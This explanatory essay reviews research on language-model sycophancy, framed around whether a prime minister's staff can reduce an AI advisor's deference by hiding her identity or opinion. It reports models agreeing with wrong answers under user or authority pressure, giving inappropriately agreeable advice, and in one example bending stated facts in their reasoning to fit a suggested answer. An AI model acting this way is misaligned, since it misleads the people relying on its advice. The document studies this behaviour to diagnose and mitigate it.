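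If Dahl's staff clear the assistant's memory and the advice gets blunter, that alone won't show that the earlier advice was deferential. A partial blind, such as deleting the profile but keeping the conversations, would remove only part of the pressure to agree.

A matched profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens of other material separated it from the message. It added 3.87 points when that material was technical questions and 1.82 when it was the persona's own conversations, perhaps because the model had already learned the profile's contents from them. Memory products, by contrast, often put a short profile close to a fresh question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction or disagreement, which is related to keeping separate memories for separate tasks.

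On average, models didn't resist a profile's influence more when the stakes were higher. The matched profile added 6.99 points on high-stakes messages and 6.94 on medium-stakes ones. The user's apparent openness to disagreement was associated with a larger difference. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to criticism and 14.0% of those from users who invited it. The messages differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a stored line like "Dislikes being second-guessed" might do Dahl more harm than her job title.

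SycoDrift's figures are probably higher than ordinary use would produce. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that they wrote the messages to suit synthetic personas, which express their preferences more plainly than real people do. Their grading also depends on knowing whether a claim deserves agreement, so it doesn't extend to open questions of advice such as Dahl's. Jain and colleagues tested advice, but with profiles they made themselves, because companies don't give researchers API access to their memory features.

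The users in these studies were either American college students or synthetic users who weren't designed to be powerful. The studies show that stored text can make a model more agreeable, and Dahl's stored text would certainly reveal her position, but they don't show that her position would add to the effect. Testing that would require giving a model two profiles of the same length and tone, one of someone who leads a three-party coalition and one of someone who runs a bakery, and asking it with each profile whether the prime minister should call an early election.

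## Whether models defer to status, to expertise or to a stated opinion

A chatbot could work out from its stored notes that Dahl is the prime minister and still give her the advice it would give a baker. Whether it does depends on what it defers to, which could be her status as prime minister, her expertise from fighting several elections, or her stated preference for a spring election. If it defers only to her opinion, hiding her name achieves nothing, and her staff should concentrate on how they word the question.

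Researchers have mostly studied deference with exam questions, where they can tell when a model has switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Two studies of small open models reached opposite conclusions about whether expertise matters.

### An opinion with and without credentials

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic subjects. In one version the user added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. They would have got some of these questions wrong anyway, but random guessing among the four options would have matched the user only 25% of the time.

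In other versions the user also described their own level. Beginners called themselves rookies or novices in a subject, intermediate users said they could handle common tasks, and advanced users introduced themselves as experts or researchers. The stated level made almost no difference to agreement, which averaged 62.8% for beginners, 60.9% for intermediate users and 62.3% for experts. The paper puts the largest difference within any one model at 4.4 percentage points, but its appendix shows a clear exception in Pythia, an old model whose agreement rose from 51% with beginners to 58% with experts.

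Grammatical person mattered more. When the prompt attributed the same wrong answer to a third person ("they believe") instead of the user ("I believe"), agreement with experts fell from 62.3% to 48.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model treats "I believe" as a direct appeal from the user and "they believe" as a detached report about someone else.

One paper concludes that models are sycophantic in response to a user's stated opinion but not to the user's authority, because they fail to represent expertise internally. Its evidence is that a model's internal activations are nearly the same for beginners, intermediate users and experts, while prompts with only an opinion form a separate cluster. But the prompts for all three levels open with a sentence about the user that the opinion-only prompts lack, and that sentence alone might explain the separation.

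The appendix also contains evidence against the conclusion. Four of the seven models were trained to follow instructions, as commercial chatbots are. The table averages the appendix's figures for how often those four agreed with the wrong answer.

| Whose opinion | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's ("I believe") | 58% | 55% | 56% |
| A third person's ("they believe") | 35% | 42% | 44% |

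Expertise made no real difference when users claimed it for themselves. When the expertise belonged to someone else, all four models agreed more with experts than with beginners, by 6 to 11 points, so they must have registered it in some form. The three models without such training showed no consistent pattern.

### The physician and the first-year student

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (July 2026), Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen found a large effect of expertise. They gave three models questions from the American medical licensing exam. After the answer options, they added a wrong hint, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." Other versions attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student or a chief resident, who is a senior doctor still in training.

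With the physician's hint, accuracy was 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The paper is unclear about the baseline for these figures. It says they cover only the questions each model had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%, but it also gives a baseline of roughly 60%. The 60% is probably the models' accuracy on the whole exam. If so, with the physician's hint the models missed between 66% and 85% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. If the figures instead cover the whole exam, accuracy fell from about 60% to between 15% and 34%.

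The comparison between the physician and the student holds under either reading, because both gave the same wrong answers to the same questions. The paper plots the student's result without stating the number and describes it as "almost no effect". It also reports that 68 answers changed after a first-year student's hint, 117 after a third-year student's and 291 after a chief resident's, apparently for Gemma.

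Llama 3.1 8B took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflict.

Yielding to a physician isn't necessarily sycophantic. Suppose that the model gets 60% of the exam right and that physicians get 85% (a made-up figure). Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. When the two disagree, the odds that the physician is right and the model wrong, rather than the other way round, are

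$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.4/3}{0.6 \times 0.15/3} \approx 3.8$$

so the model should usually switch. If a first-year student gets 35% right, the same calculation gives odds of about 0.36, and the model should keep its own answer. A model that only wanted to be right would therefore follow the physician and ignore the student, which is roughly what the three models did. They scored badly because the researchers made every hint wrong.

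Dahl's preference for a spring election is much weaker evidence that spring is the best time, so it would be harder to defend a model that gave her office as much weight as a physician's licence.

The models' written reasoning is more worrying. On a question about a diabetic patient, Gemma worked out the correct changes in the urine with and without the physician's hint, but with the hint it chose an option that contradicted its own reasoning. Qwen instead changed the facts. Without a hint, it correctly linked a newborn's caramel-like smell to maple syrup urine disease, but with the physician's hint it called the smell a sign of a different disorder that fitted the suggested answer. If an assistant listed serious risks to Dahl and then recommended going ahead, its advice would at least look odd. She would find it harder to notice that it had played down the risks to suit the recommendation.

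Joswin and colleagues say that authority "erases" the right answer inside the model. Probes trained to read the answer from the model's internal numbers did switch to the wrong one after the hint. But they found this on questions where the model was about to give the wrong answer, so those numbers would have pointed to it whether or not the right answer had been erased. Gemma's correct reasoning about the diabetic patient also suggests that the knowledge was still available.

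### Explaining the disagreement

Joswin and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in experimental design. A board-certified physician holds a recognised position, whereas Wang and colleagues' labels mostly describe skill. The physician is also commenting on medicine, while Joswin and colleagues say the earlier study paired experts with questions at random, so that someone in machine learning might comment on biology. Wang and colleagues' own description of how they chose the subjects is ambiguous on this point. Models might also discount expertise that users claim for themselves, since anybody can claim to be a professor. The hint about the physician also came after the question, whereas Wang and colleagues put the opinion first.

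The explanation about self-description has the best support, because Wang and colleagues' figures show that expertise mattered only in the third person. However, models still agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe" at every level of expertise, so they seem to discount the user's credentials but not the user's opinion.

The order of the prompt has a smaller effect. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, gave five small models a fictional professor's biography and the professor's wrong answer to an MMLU question. Moving the wrong answer later in the prompt raised agreement by 2.6 to 9.9 points. The paper says the answer moved from before the question to after it, but the appendix lists the question first in both versions, so the change may only have been whether the answer or the biography came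 last. Order alone can't explain why the physician's hint had more effect than the student's, because both hints were in the same place.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated which words contributed most to each answer. In four of the five models, the assertion made up a larger share of the professor's influence when the model gave in than when it resisted. They take this to mean that models respond to the claim rather than the credentials. But every professor had impressive credentials, and every version included the biography, so the experiment can't show what would happen without credentials.

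The remaining explanation, and the one that matters most for Dahl, is that models defer to recognised office rather than to competence. None of these experiments isolates the effect of office. A board-certified physician, for example, both holds a position and knows more medicine than a student. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare people who are equally knowledgeable but differ in rank, such as a hospital's director and a consultant with the same training.

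### Trusting a source and agreeing with a user

Kumar and Chopra (September 2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, directly compared the influence of a user with that of an outside source. They asked eight models trivia questions and presented the same wrong answer either in a sentence beginning "According to the verified source" or in one where the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the answer. The table gives the change in wrong answers for five of the models, compared with a prompt that contained neither sentence.

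| Model | Verified source, percentage points | Self-declared expert user, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 ignored the expert user almost completely but often followed the source, while Gemini-3.1-Pro ignored both. The gap between the user's effect and the source's was smaller in the remaining models. In Qwen3.5, for example, the user had 85% as much effect as the source.

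The two sentences don't match perfectly, because "pretty sure" is a hedge and "verified" is a strong endorsement. Kumar and Chopra therefore tested three open models with another version, which first labelled the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user and then quoted the same claim. The models still agreed more with the source, by 20 points for Qwen3.5, 34 for OLMo-3.1 and 50 for GPT-OSS.

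They also tested whether one internal mechanism explains both kinds of agreement. They averaged a model's internal numbers over prompts where a source endorsed a wrong answer and subtracted the average over neutral prompts. The difference gives a direction, $\hat{v}$, along which the source's endorsement moves the model. They could then remove that component from the internal numbers $h$ while the model was answering:

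$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

They made another direction in the same way from prompts where a user endorsed the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 points | +8.4 points |
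| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 points | −16.1 points |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 points | −37.2 points |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 points | −33.8 points |

Removing the user direction hardly changed how much the models trusted a source. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. Still, a developer could apparently train a model to stop agreeing with its users without much reducing its trust in sources. This may have happened with GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, although nobody outside the companies can inspect how they trained them.

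This helps explain the first two studies. The physician in Joswin and colleagues' hints was an outside source, while the professor in Wang and colleagues' main experiment was the user. It also complicates Wang and colleagues' finding that "I believe" sways models more than "they believe". They tested small, older models, three of which had not been trained to follow instructions. An outside source with a strong enough endorsement sways most of the newer models more than the user does.

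For Dahl, the results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 are encouraging, because the models hardly deferred to a user who stated an opinion and claimed expertise. But the user was always an expert rather than a minister, and the questions had known answers. Many of the newer models that Botas and colleagues tested still moved towards users' opinions on ordinary propositions, so resistance on trivia may not carry over to advice.

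### When the model is unsure

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about an early election. In May 2026, Guo, Yan and colleagues tested whether models yield more when they are unsure (*It's Not Always Sycophancy*, 2026). They asked a model each question from exams in medicine, economics and business up to 100 times and used the entropy of its answers, $H$, to measure its uncertainty. $H$ is zero if the model always picks the same option. They then gave the model a shorter version of the question, suggested a new, wrong option, and asked whether it wanted to switch.

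On the economics questions, seven models switched 10.1% of the time on average when $H$ was zero and 37.6% of the time when it was above zero. The rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 5.5% to 21.9% for GPT-5.4.

Guo and colleagues compare this with psychologists' distinction between two reasons for conforming. People may go along with others to avoid conflict, or because they are unsure and assume that the others know better. Flattering a prime minister would resemble conforming to avoid conflict. Following the physician in the exam could come from assuming that the physician knows better, and the calculation above shows that following can be reasonable.

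The suggestion also came in three versions. The neutral version only asked the model to consider another option, the assertive one began "I believe the correct answer is", and the authoritative one said that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had just reviewed the question and suggested that option. Models generally switched more often for the assertive version than for the neutral one, and most often for the authoritative one. Authority raised the rate of switching in Mistral and Qwen even when the model had been certain, but in GPT-5.4 it had an effect only as uncertainty grew. The paper plots these effects but doesn't give their sizes.

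Guo and colleagues describe this as a response to the user's expertise, but in the authoritative version the user only reports other people's opinions. The prompt changes the grammatical person and the authority at the same time, and a panel that has "just reviewed this question" also sounds more careful than a user with a hunch. The result is therefore better evidence of how models respond to sources than of how they respond to expert users, and in that respect it is consistent with Kumar and Chopra.

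GPT-5.4's pattern is worrying for Dahl because tests on questions with clear answers would make such a model look more independent than it would be when asked about an early election, where it has good reason to be uncertain.

### Power relations between AI agents

Physicians, professors and panels of economists have relevant knowledge, but a prime minister can have power over people who know more about the subject than she does. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), at the University of North Carolina, studied power in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* They had models play people of different rank and talk to each other. The 14 pairs of roles included a justice and a lawyer, a chief financial officer and an accountant, and a head chef and a sous chef.

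In one experiment, one of two agents tried to persuade the other on a subject that suited their jobs. The opening arguments came from an existing collection of dialogues, and the models continued from there. GPT-5 then judged whether the listener had changed its position.

| Model | Persuaded by a lower-ranking agent | Persuaded by a higher-ranking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% |
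| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Phi-3 | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% |

The higher-ranking agent did better in all six models, but by only 1.6 to 6.4 points. Agents also complied slightly more often with unsafe requests from a superior, by 2.0 to 3.7 points.

Even these small differences may not all be due to deference. The same model wrote both sides of the conversation, so an agent playing a justice might have argued more forcefully than one playing a lawyer. The design also paired every high-ranking persuader with a low-ranking listener, so the listener might have given in because it was playing a subordinate, whoever was speaking.

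An assistant doesn't normally play the role of a subordinate, but the instruction "You assist staff in the prime minister's office" comes close to assigning it that role. This could make a model more compliant with everyone who uses the system, so comparing its answers to Dahl with its answers to her aides wouldn't reveal the effect.

In *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, a report on the same study, Dolan (2026) adds that the GPT models suppressed these effects when the researchers told them to ignore differences in power, but the open models did not. An office that can't hide Dahl's rank could therefore try telling the assistant to disregard it, although an instruction that works in role-play might not work on real advice.

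*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), another study of pairs of models, suggests that rank matters less than ability. When two models were equally capable, describing one as higher in status made the other defer more. A real difference in capability had more than twice the effect on a standard scale. When the researchers gave the weaker model the higher status, the labels stopped having an effect, and each model deferred to the other about 75% of the time. If assistants treated people the same way, Dahl's rank might have little influence on questions where the model knows more than she does.

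No published experiment seems to have made the user a president, minister or chief executive, kept the question and the opinion fixed, and measured whether the advice changed. Vijjini and colleagues came closest with justices and chief financial officers, but models played those roles for each other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose mismatched profiles that differed in occupation, age, gender, politics and ethnicity, so their results can't isolate the effect of rank either. It is a plausible guess that an assistant defers to Dahl because of her office, but the evidence for it is indirect: small effects between agents and larger effects of expertise.

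### Rewriting "I think" as "a senior official thinks"

The evidence that models defer to stated opinions is much firmer than the evidence that they defer to rank, so a filter might put Dahl's opinion in the third person. It could change "I think we should call an election this spring" to "A senior official thinks the government should call an election this spring." The new sentence hides her name and avoids "I think", but it also presents her opinion as that of an authority.

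A change like this would have helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the four models trained to follow instructions agreed with a wrong answer 56% of the time when the user claimed to be an expert and 44% of the time when the expert was somebody else. But when Guo and colleagues made almost the same change as the filter, replacing "I believe" with the opinion of a physician or a panel of senior economists, their models generally yielded more. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 also ignored the expert user and followed the verified source in Kumar and Chopra's study. With models like these, the filter could lead the assistant to accept a view it would otherwise have resisted.

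Nobody has tested this exact rewrite. "A senior official" is a weaker endorsement than "the verified source", and when Kumar and Chopra compared hedged and verified suggestions from a source in five open models, the hedged ones changed fewer answers. An official who favours an election may also look like an interested party, unlike a trivia source. The safest version leaves the opinion out. If Dahl wants the assistant to challenge it, her staff could write "One view is that the government should call an election this spring", which gives no rank. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the four models agreed least with a wrong answer when it came from a third person with no expertise, at 35%.

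The same problem affects documents the filter doesn't touch. If Dahl's staff attach a polling memo that recommends a spring election, the assistant may treat it as a source. Kumar and Chopra found that models also followed a wrong endorsement when it appeared in a retrieved document, and that removing the user direction did less to prevent this than removing the source direction. The people who wrote the memo work for Dahl and know what she wants to hear, so her opinion could reach the assistant as someone else's finding, even if her name and words never do.

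## Whether partial blinding still reduces deference

Dahl's staff can delete her name and title and still leave a question that points to a prime minister. One might conclude that they shouldn't bother. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model can infer who is asking, or at least that the asker holds high office.
2. A model that has inferred this gives the same advice as a model that someone has told.
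3. So hiding the asker's identity achieves nothing.

The first premise is true only to a degree. In the illustrative figures for the prime minister's office, Dahl's question alone raised the probability that she was asking to 34%, which is only a suspicion. A stored profile or a run of revealing questions could raise it close to 100%, and in those cases whether the argument holds depends on the second premise.

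### Why a guess might count as much as a name

The argument holds even if the model never explicitly works out who is writing. "Ingrid Dahl here" affects the reply through what the model has learned to associate with those words, and so does "my own backbenchers". If the two phrases put the model in the same internal state, they will produce the same advice, even if the model would refuse to name the writer. On this view, an explicit statement of who is asking is one more cue, though a strong one.

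There is some evidence that unstated assumptions about a user cause sycophancy. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes a way to get models to state what they assume about the user. The researchers trained probes on the internal numbers that go with those assumptions, then used the probes to adjust how sycophantic the replies were. Nobody tells a model its assumptions, so this is roughly what the second premise predicts. However, the assumptions that stood out were about what users want, not who they are. The most frequent two-word phrase was "seeking validation", which a model could assume about a baker as easily as about Dahl.

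### How the advice might depend on the guess

Let $d(p)$ be the chance that the model gives way to the asker's view, when it shouldn't, if it puts probability $p$ on a leader asking. A model that has seen Dahl's name is at $d(1)$, and a model that is sure no leader is asking is at $d(0)$. The share of a perfect blind's benefit that a partial blind keeps is

$$\text{benefit kept} = \frac{d(1) - d(p)}{d(1) - d(0)}$$

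Suppose $d(0)$ is 20% and $d(1)$ is 40%. The table shows what happens at 34%, and at the 72% that the same office reached when the model also had a cue from Dahl's style.

| How $d$ rises with $p$ | Chance of giving way at 34% | Benefit kept at 34% | Benefit kept at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 26.8% | 66% | 28% |
| With the square of $p$ (slowly, then fast) | 22.3% | 88% | 48% |
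| With the square root of $p$ (fast, then slowly) | 31.7% | 42% | 15% |
| All at once, above 30% | 40% | None | None |
| All at once, above 50% | 20% | All | None |

The share of the benefit that partial blinding keeps depends only on the shape of the curve between the 20% and 40% endpoints, not on the endpoints themselves. The endpoints do affect how much Dahl gains in total. The model gives way to anybody 20% of the time, so even a perfect blind would only halve the rate at which it gives way to her, from 40% to 20%.

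Each shape corresponds to a way the model might handle uncertainty about the asker. If it assumes a single identity in each reply, and assumes "leader" with probability $p$, the curve is a straight line. If it always assumes the more likely identity, the curve jumps at 50%. If it has learned to be tactful whenever someone important might be reading, the curve would jump much earlier, and blinding would fail at 34%. On a public chatbot, where the same question left the probability at 0.04%, blinding would keep at least 98% of its benefit in every row of the table.

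Nobody seems to have measured this curve for leaders. The nearest evidence is a study of film recommendations, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026). The researchers wrote 50 sets of short conversations, matched except for cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a festival or a piece of slang, and ended each conversation with a request for five films. They measured how much the cues changed the recommendations and the internal numbers of five small models. In the conditions with the clearest effects, larger internal changes went with larger changes in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. That looks more like a gradual curve than a jump. But the internal change isn't a probability, and the researchers say they can't separate a response to the user's identity from a response to the topics the cues brought up.

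They also tested two cues together, such as one for race and one for age. The combined shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. If each cue alone shifted the film recommendations by 10 units, both together would shift them by about 12 to 14, and removing one would still leave a shift of 10. If cues to rank behave like this, deleting Dahl's title while leaving an equally strong cue would remove only about 20% to 30% of their combined effect. Part of the shortfall may come from how the shifts were measured, though, because almost any change of wording moves the recommendations a little, and adding two separate shifts counts that movement twice.

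### Stated and implied identity

All of this assumes that only the model's guess about the asker matters, so that a guess the model is certain of has the same effect as being told the name. Researchers have tested this assumption with race, gender and age by comparing models given a label such as "User is a Black male" with models given only hints.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and law to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The right answers didn't depend on race or gender. They signalled race in four ways: a label in a line formatted like a stored memory, a typical first name in the same kind of line, earlier conversations by real users, and a rewrite of the request in African American English. For each cue, they measured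 how much the model's answer to each request differed from its answer without any cue.

Hints about a user's race and explicit labels shifted answers in only moderately similar ways. Shifts for one racial group under different kinds of cue had an average correlation of 0.66, while shifts for Black and white users under the same kind of cue had a correlation of 0.98. So the way a prompt conveyed race mattered more than which race it conveyed. The label also produced a larger difference between answers to the two groups than names or past conversations did.

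The same study contains evidence for the futility argument. The researchers asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts, then tested whether the guess or the intended race better predicted the advice. The guess was a significant predictor in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and in those seven it had a larger effect than the intended race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, guessing that a user was Black rather than white was associated with a difference of $1,239, compared with $238 for the intended race. A model that does guess Dahl's rank might therefore act on the guess.

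But the models seldom guessed race from hints. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users from the label more than 99% of the time. Llama identified them from dialect 14.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 9.7%, and every model did so from past conversations less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate from names, at up to 35.6%. So in these tests, hiding the label usually hid the user's race. However, the guesses came from separate prompts, so they may not match what the models inferred while giving advice.

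A model's advice can also change without the model guessing who is asking. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. On the curve, the wording moved $d$ while $p$ stayed at zero. If a politician's phrasing works the same way, Dahl's staff could reduce the model's accuracy at guessing the asker to chance and still get softened advice.

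Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a larger gap between labels and hints. They ran 1,666 questions through seven models with six kinds of cue to age, gender or race, and tested for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait. When users stated the trait themselves, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. That fell to 9 when the models saw only past conversations by real people, and to 1 when they saw a name typical of a group in the system prompt.

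Counts of significant results don't show how big the differences were, and the wide variation between conversations can hide a real effect. But some differences were large. When the prompt stated their age, and only then, older users got salary recommendations up to 5,000 dollars higher and were advised to see a doctor over ten percentage points more often. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a stated trait as a request to take it into account. If so, a model would be more likely to tailor its answer to a prime minister when the user asks "As prime minister, should I call an early election?" than when the user only mentions backbenchers.

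If so, being told raises $p$ to 1 and also invites the model to use the information. Deleting the statement would remove the invitation even if the model could still guess. Suppose the model defers 40% of the time when Dahl states her office but 30% of the time when it has worked out her office with certainty. Blinding would then keep half its benefit even when the first premise is completely true.

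### What stating an identity does to the quality of a reply

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated and implied identity on two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models completed 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Each prompt either included a one-line biography, such as one describing a Black male sales executive, or had no biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

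Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when a biography described the user as Black than when it described him as white. Without biographies, the gap between African American and standard English was only 0.6 points. Responses to Black and Singaporean biographies were also slightly less similar to the Wikipedia sentences the prompts came from. With dialect, that gap narrowed for African American English and reversed for Singapore English, though all these similarity differences were below 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

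The most relevant result for Dahl is that the models' sentences were slightly less negative than Wikipedia's when users stated that they were Black or Singaporean. This softening mostly disappeared when users wrote in dialect instead. For example, when users who stated either identity asked about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman, both models' replies were mostly vague, with phrases like "legal trouble". When the prompt was in dialect, the replies were explicit that he had been to prison. This is close to what Dahl's staff hope for, a model that stops softening bad news once the label is gone. But the example is hand-picked, and the average differences were small.

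The headline result about refusals is weaker than it looks, because only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and Qwen had none. The rest of Gemma's failures were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. The Black biography accounted for 630 of these evasions, African American English for 116 and standard English without a biography for 95. By subtraction, the white and Singaporean biographies together produced about 850, so adding a biography caused many more failures, whatever race it stated. Perhaps the extra sentence made the task harder to understand.

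Hints can also have a worse effect than labels. Haq and Saldías cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the prompt named their race but associated their dialect with negative traits. Training seems to have changed how the models respond to the label but not to the dialect. Something similar could happen with rank. If a company had trained its model not to flatter politicians who give their names and titles, deleting Dahl's name and title might keep that training from taking effect.

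These results about race don't apply directly to political office. Hints about race were mostly too weak for the models to recognise, whereas a question about calling an election is a strong hint about rank. Companies have also worked hard to stop their models from treating racial groups differently, and nobody outside them knows whether they have done the same for rank. The experiments also measured salaries, medical advice and refusals, not whether a model gave in to a user's opinion. In the SycoDrift experiments, which did measure agreement, a one-paragraph profile of a user raised inappropriate agreement about four times as much as that user's own conversations did. So it is reasonable to expect that stating Dahl's office has more effect than implying it, but no experiment shows how much more.

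### When the tone matters more than the title

An important person's prose may influence a model more than their credentials do. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, 2026) tested both influences on open models, using questions from TruthfulQA that people often answer with a common misconception. The user made a false claim, and the researchers varied the user's stated credentials and the sophistication of the language. In some of the models, sophisticated language produced more deference than stated expertise did.

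A model can respond more to tone than to claimed expertise without responding much to tone, because users' own claims to expertise made almost no difference in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Still, for models that respond more to tone, deleting "Prime Minister" but leaving the polished official prose removes the weaker cue. Having an aide retype the question in the office's official style could even increase deference.

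Maraia and colleagues also found significant differences between regional varieties of Spanish and of Portuguese. A filter that works well in one country might therefore work less well in another with the same language. Their study concerns factual claims and expertise, so applying it to an election and a prime minister is again an extrapolation. When a question has no factual answer, tone might matter less because it can't move the model away from a fact, or more because no fact constrains the model's answer.

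### Hiding the opinion and leaving the name

Dahl's staff could also leave her identity in and remove only her opinion. The most direct evidence for doing this comes from *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, varying how certain the user sounded, whether the statement began with "I" or "the user", and whether it affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement.

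Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while those to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Among statements, sycophancy was lowest for plain assertions, higher for "I believe" and highest for "I am convinced". None of the prompts gave the user a name or rank, so the differences came entirely from how the user worded the claim.

The researchers then tried several ways of treating statements before a model answered them. The table converts their statistical estimates into odds.

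| Treatment of the user's statement | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no treatment |
|---|---|
| A separate model turns it into a question, and the answering model sees only the question | About a fifth |
| The answering model restates it as a question, then answers | About two fifths |
| The answering model gets an instruction not to be sycophantic | About half |
| The answering model changes "I" to "the user", then answers | About four fifths |

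The first treatment is a real blind because the answering model never receives the user's opinion. It did better than the second, which left the opinion in the input, so withholding the opinion probably helps more than rephrasing it. The last treatment did little. The researchers tested it on a different set of statements, where the plain instruction again worked better. Changing "I think we should call an election" to "the user thinks we should call an election" would therefore be a poor substitute for asking whether to call one.

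This result calls for caution because the grading partly guarantees it. A reply can't agree excessively with an opinion nobody has expressed, so questions were bound to score lower on some of the graders' criteria. A stricter test would check whether a model gives opposite verdicts on the same claim when one user says they believe it and another says they believe it is false. Sycophancy was also rare overall, with a median score of 1 out of 15. The study didn't test messages that combine an opinion with a question, as Dahl's original message does: "I'm inclined to call an early election this spring. Should I?"

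The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, offers the explanation that models seem to infer how committed users are to their positions. It notes that the prompts were synthetic and each conversation had only one message. None of the topics was political, though like the question of an early election, they had no clearly correct answer.

Hiding the opinion, unlike hiding identity, can lower the whole curve, including $d(0)$. Suppose that a neutral question halves the chance that the model gives way, to 10% for an ordinary user and 20% for a leader. The model would then give way to a fully identified Dahl 20% of the time, as often as it would if her staff had hidden her identity perfectly but left her opinion in. If her opinion were hidden and the model were 34% sure that she was asking, the straight-line figure would be 13.4%.

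The two kinds of blinding also support each other. If Dahl has told newspapers that she favours a spring election, a model that recognises her may draw on those reports even if the question doesn't reveal her opinion. A model that can tell only that the asker is probably a prime minister has less evidence of the asker's opinion, though it might still guess that leaders who ask about early elections usually want one.

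### How a partial blind can make things worse

A model can infer from visible deletions that somebody important is asking. Suppose that the office's filter replaces names and titles with "REDACTED", and that the word appears in 45% of Dahl's messages but only 5% of her aides', because aides rarely mention their own titles. If this cue is independent of the others, seeing it multiplies the odds that Dahl is the asker by nine, from 20:39 to 180:39, and raises the probability from 34% to 82%. If the benefit of blinding falls in a straight line as that probability rises, the share kept drops from 66% to 18%. These figures are made up, and there seems to be no published test of how redaction marks affect a model's advice.

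The wording that replaces a name probably matters too. Kumar and Chopra found that adding a neutral factual note to a question changed at most 2.9% of answers in the open models they tested it on, far fewer than a note citing a "verified source" did. Replacing Dahl's name with "a user" is therefore less risky than replacing it with "a senior government source".

Telling a model to ignore the asker's identity can also backfire. When Yan and colleagues told models to ignore demographics, the instruction sometimes moved the film recommendations of one model, Mistral 7B, further towards the stereotype. Such an instruction may draw the model's attention to what it is supposed to ignore.

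A model that isn't given the asker's name may also guess wrongly who is asking instead of remaining neutral. When Tonneau and colleagues gave models requests with no racial cues, Llama and OLMo guessed that nearly every user was white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered that it didn't know. A model might likewise make a default assumption about who asks about early elections. If it assumed Dahl was an opposition strategist, it could explain how to bring down the government, and she would have been better off including her name in the prompt.

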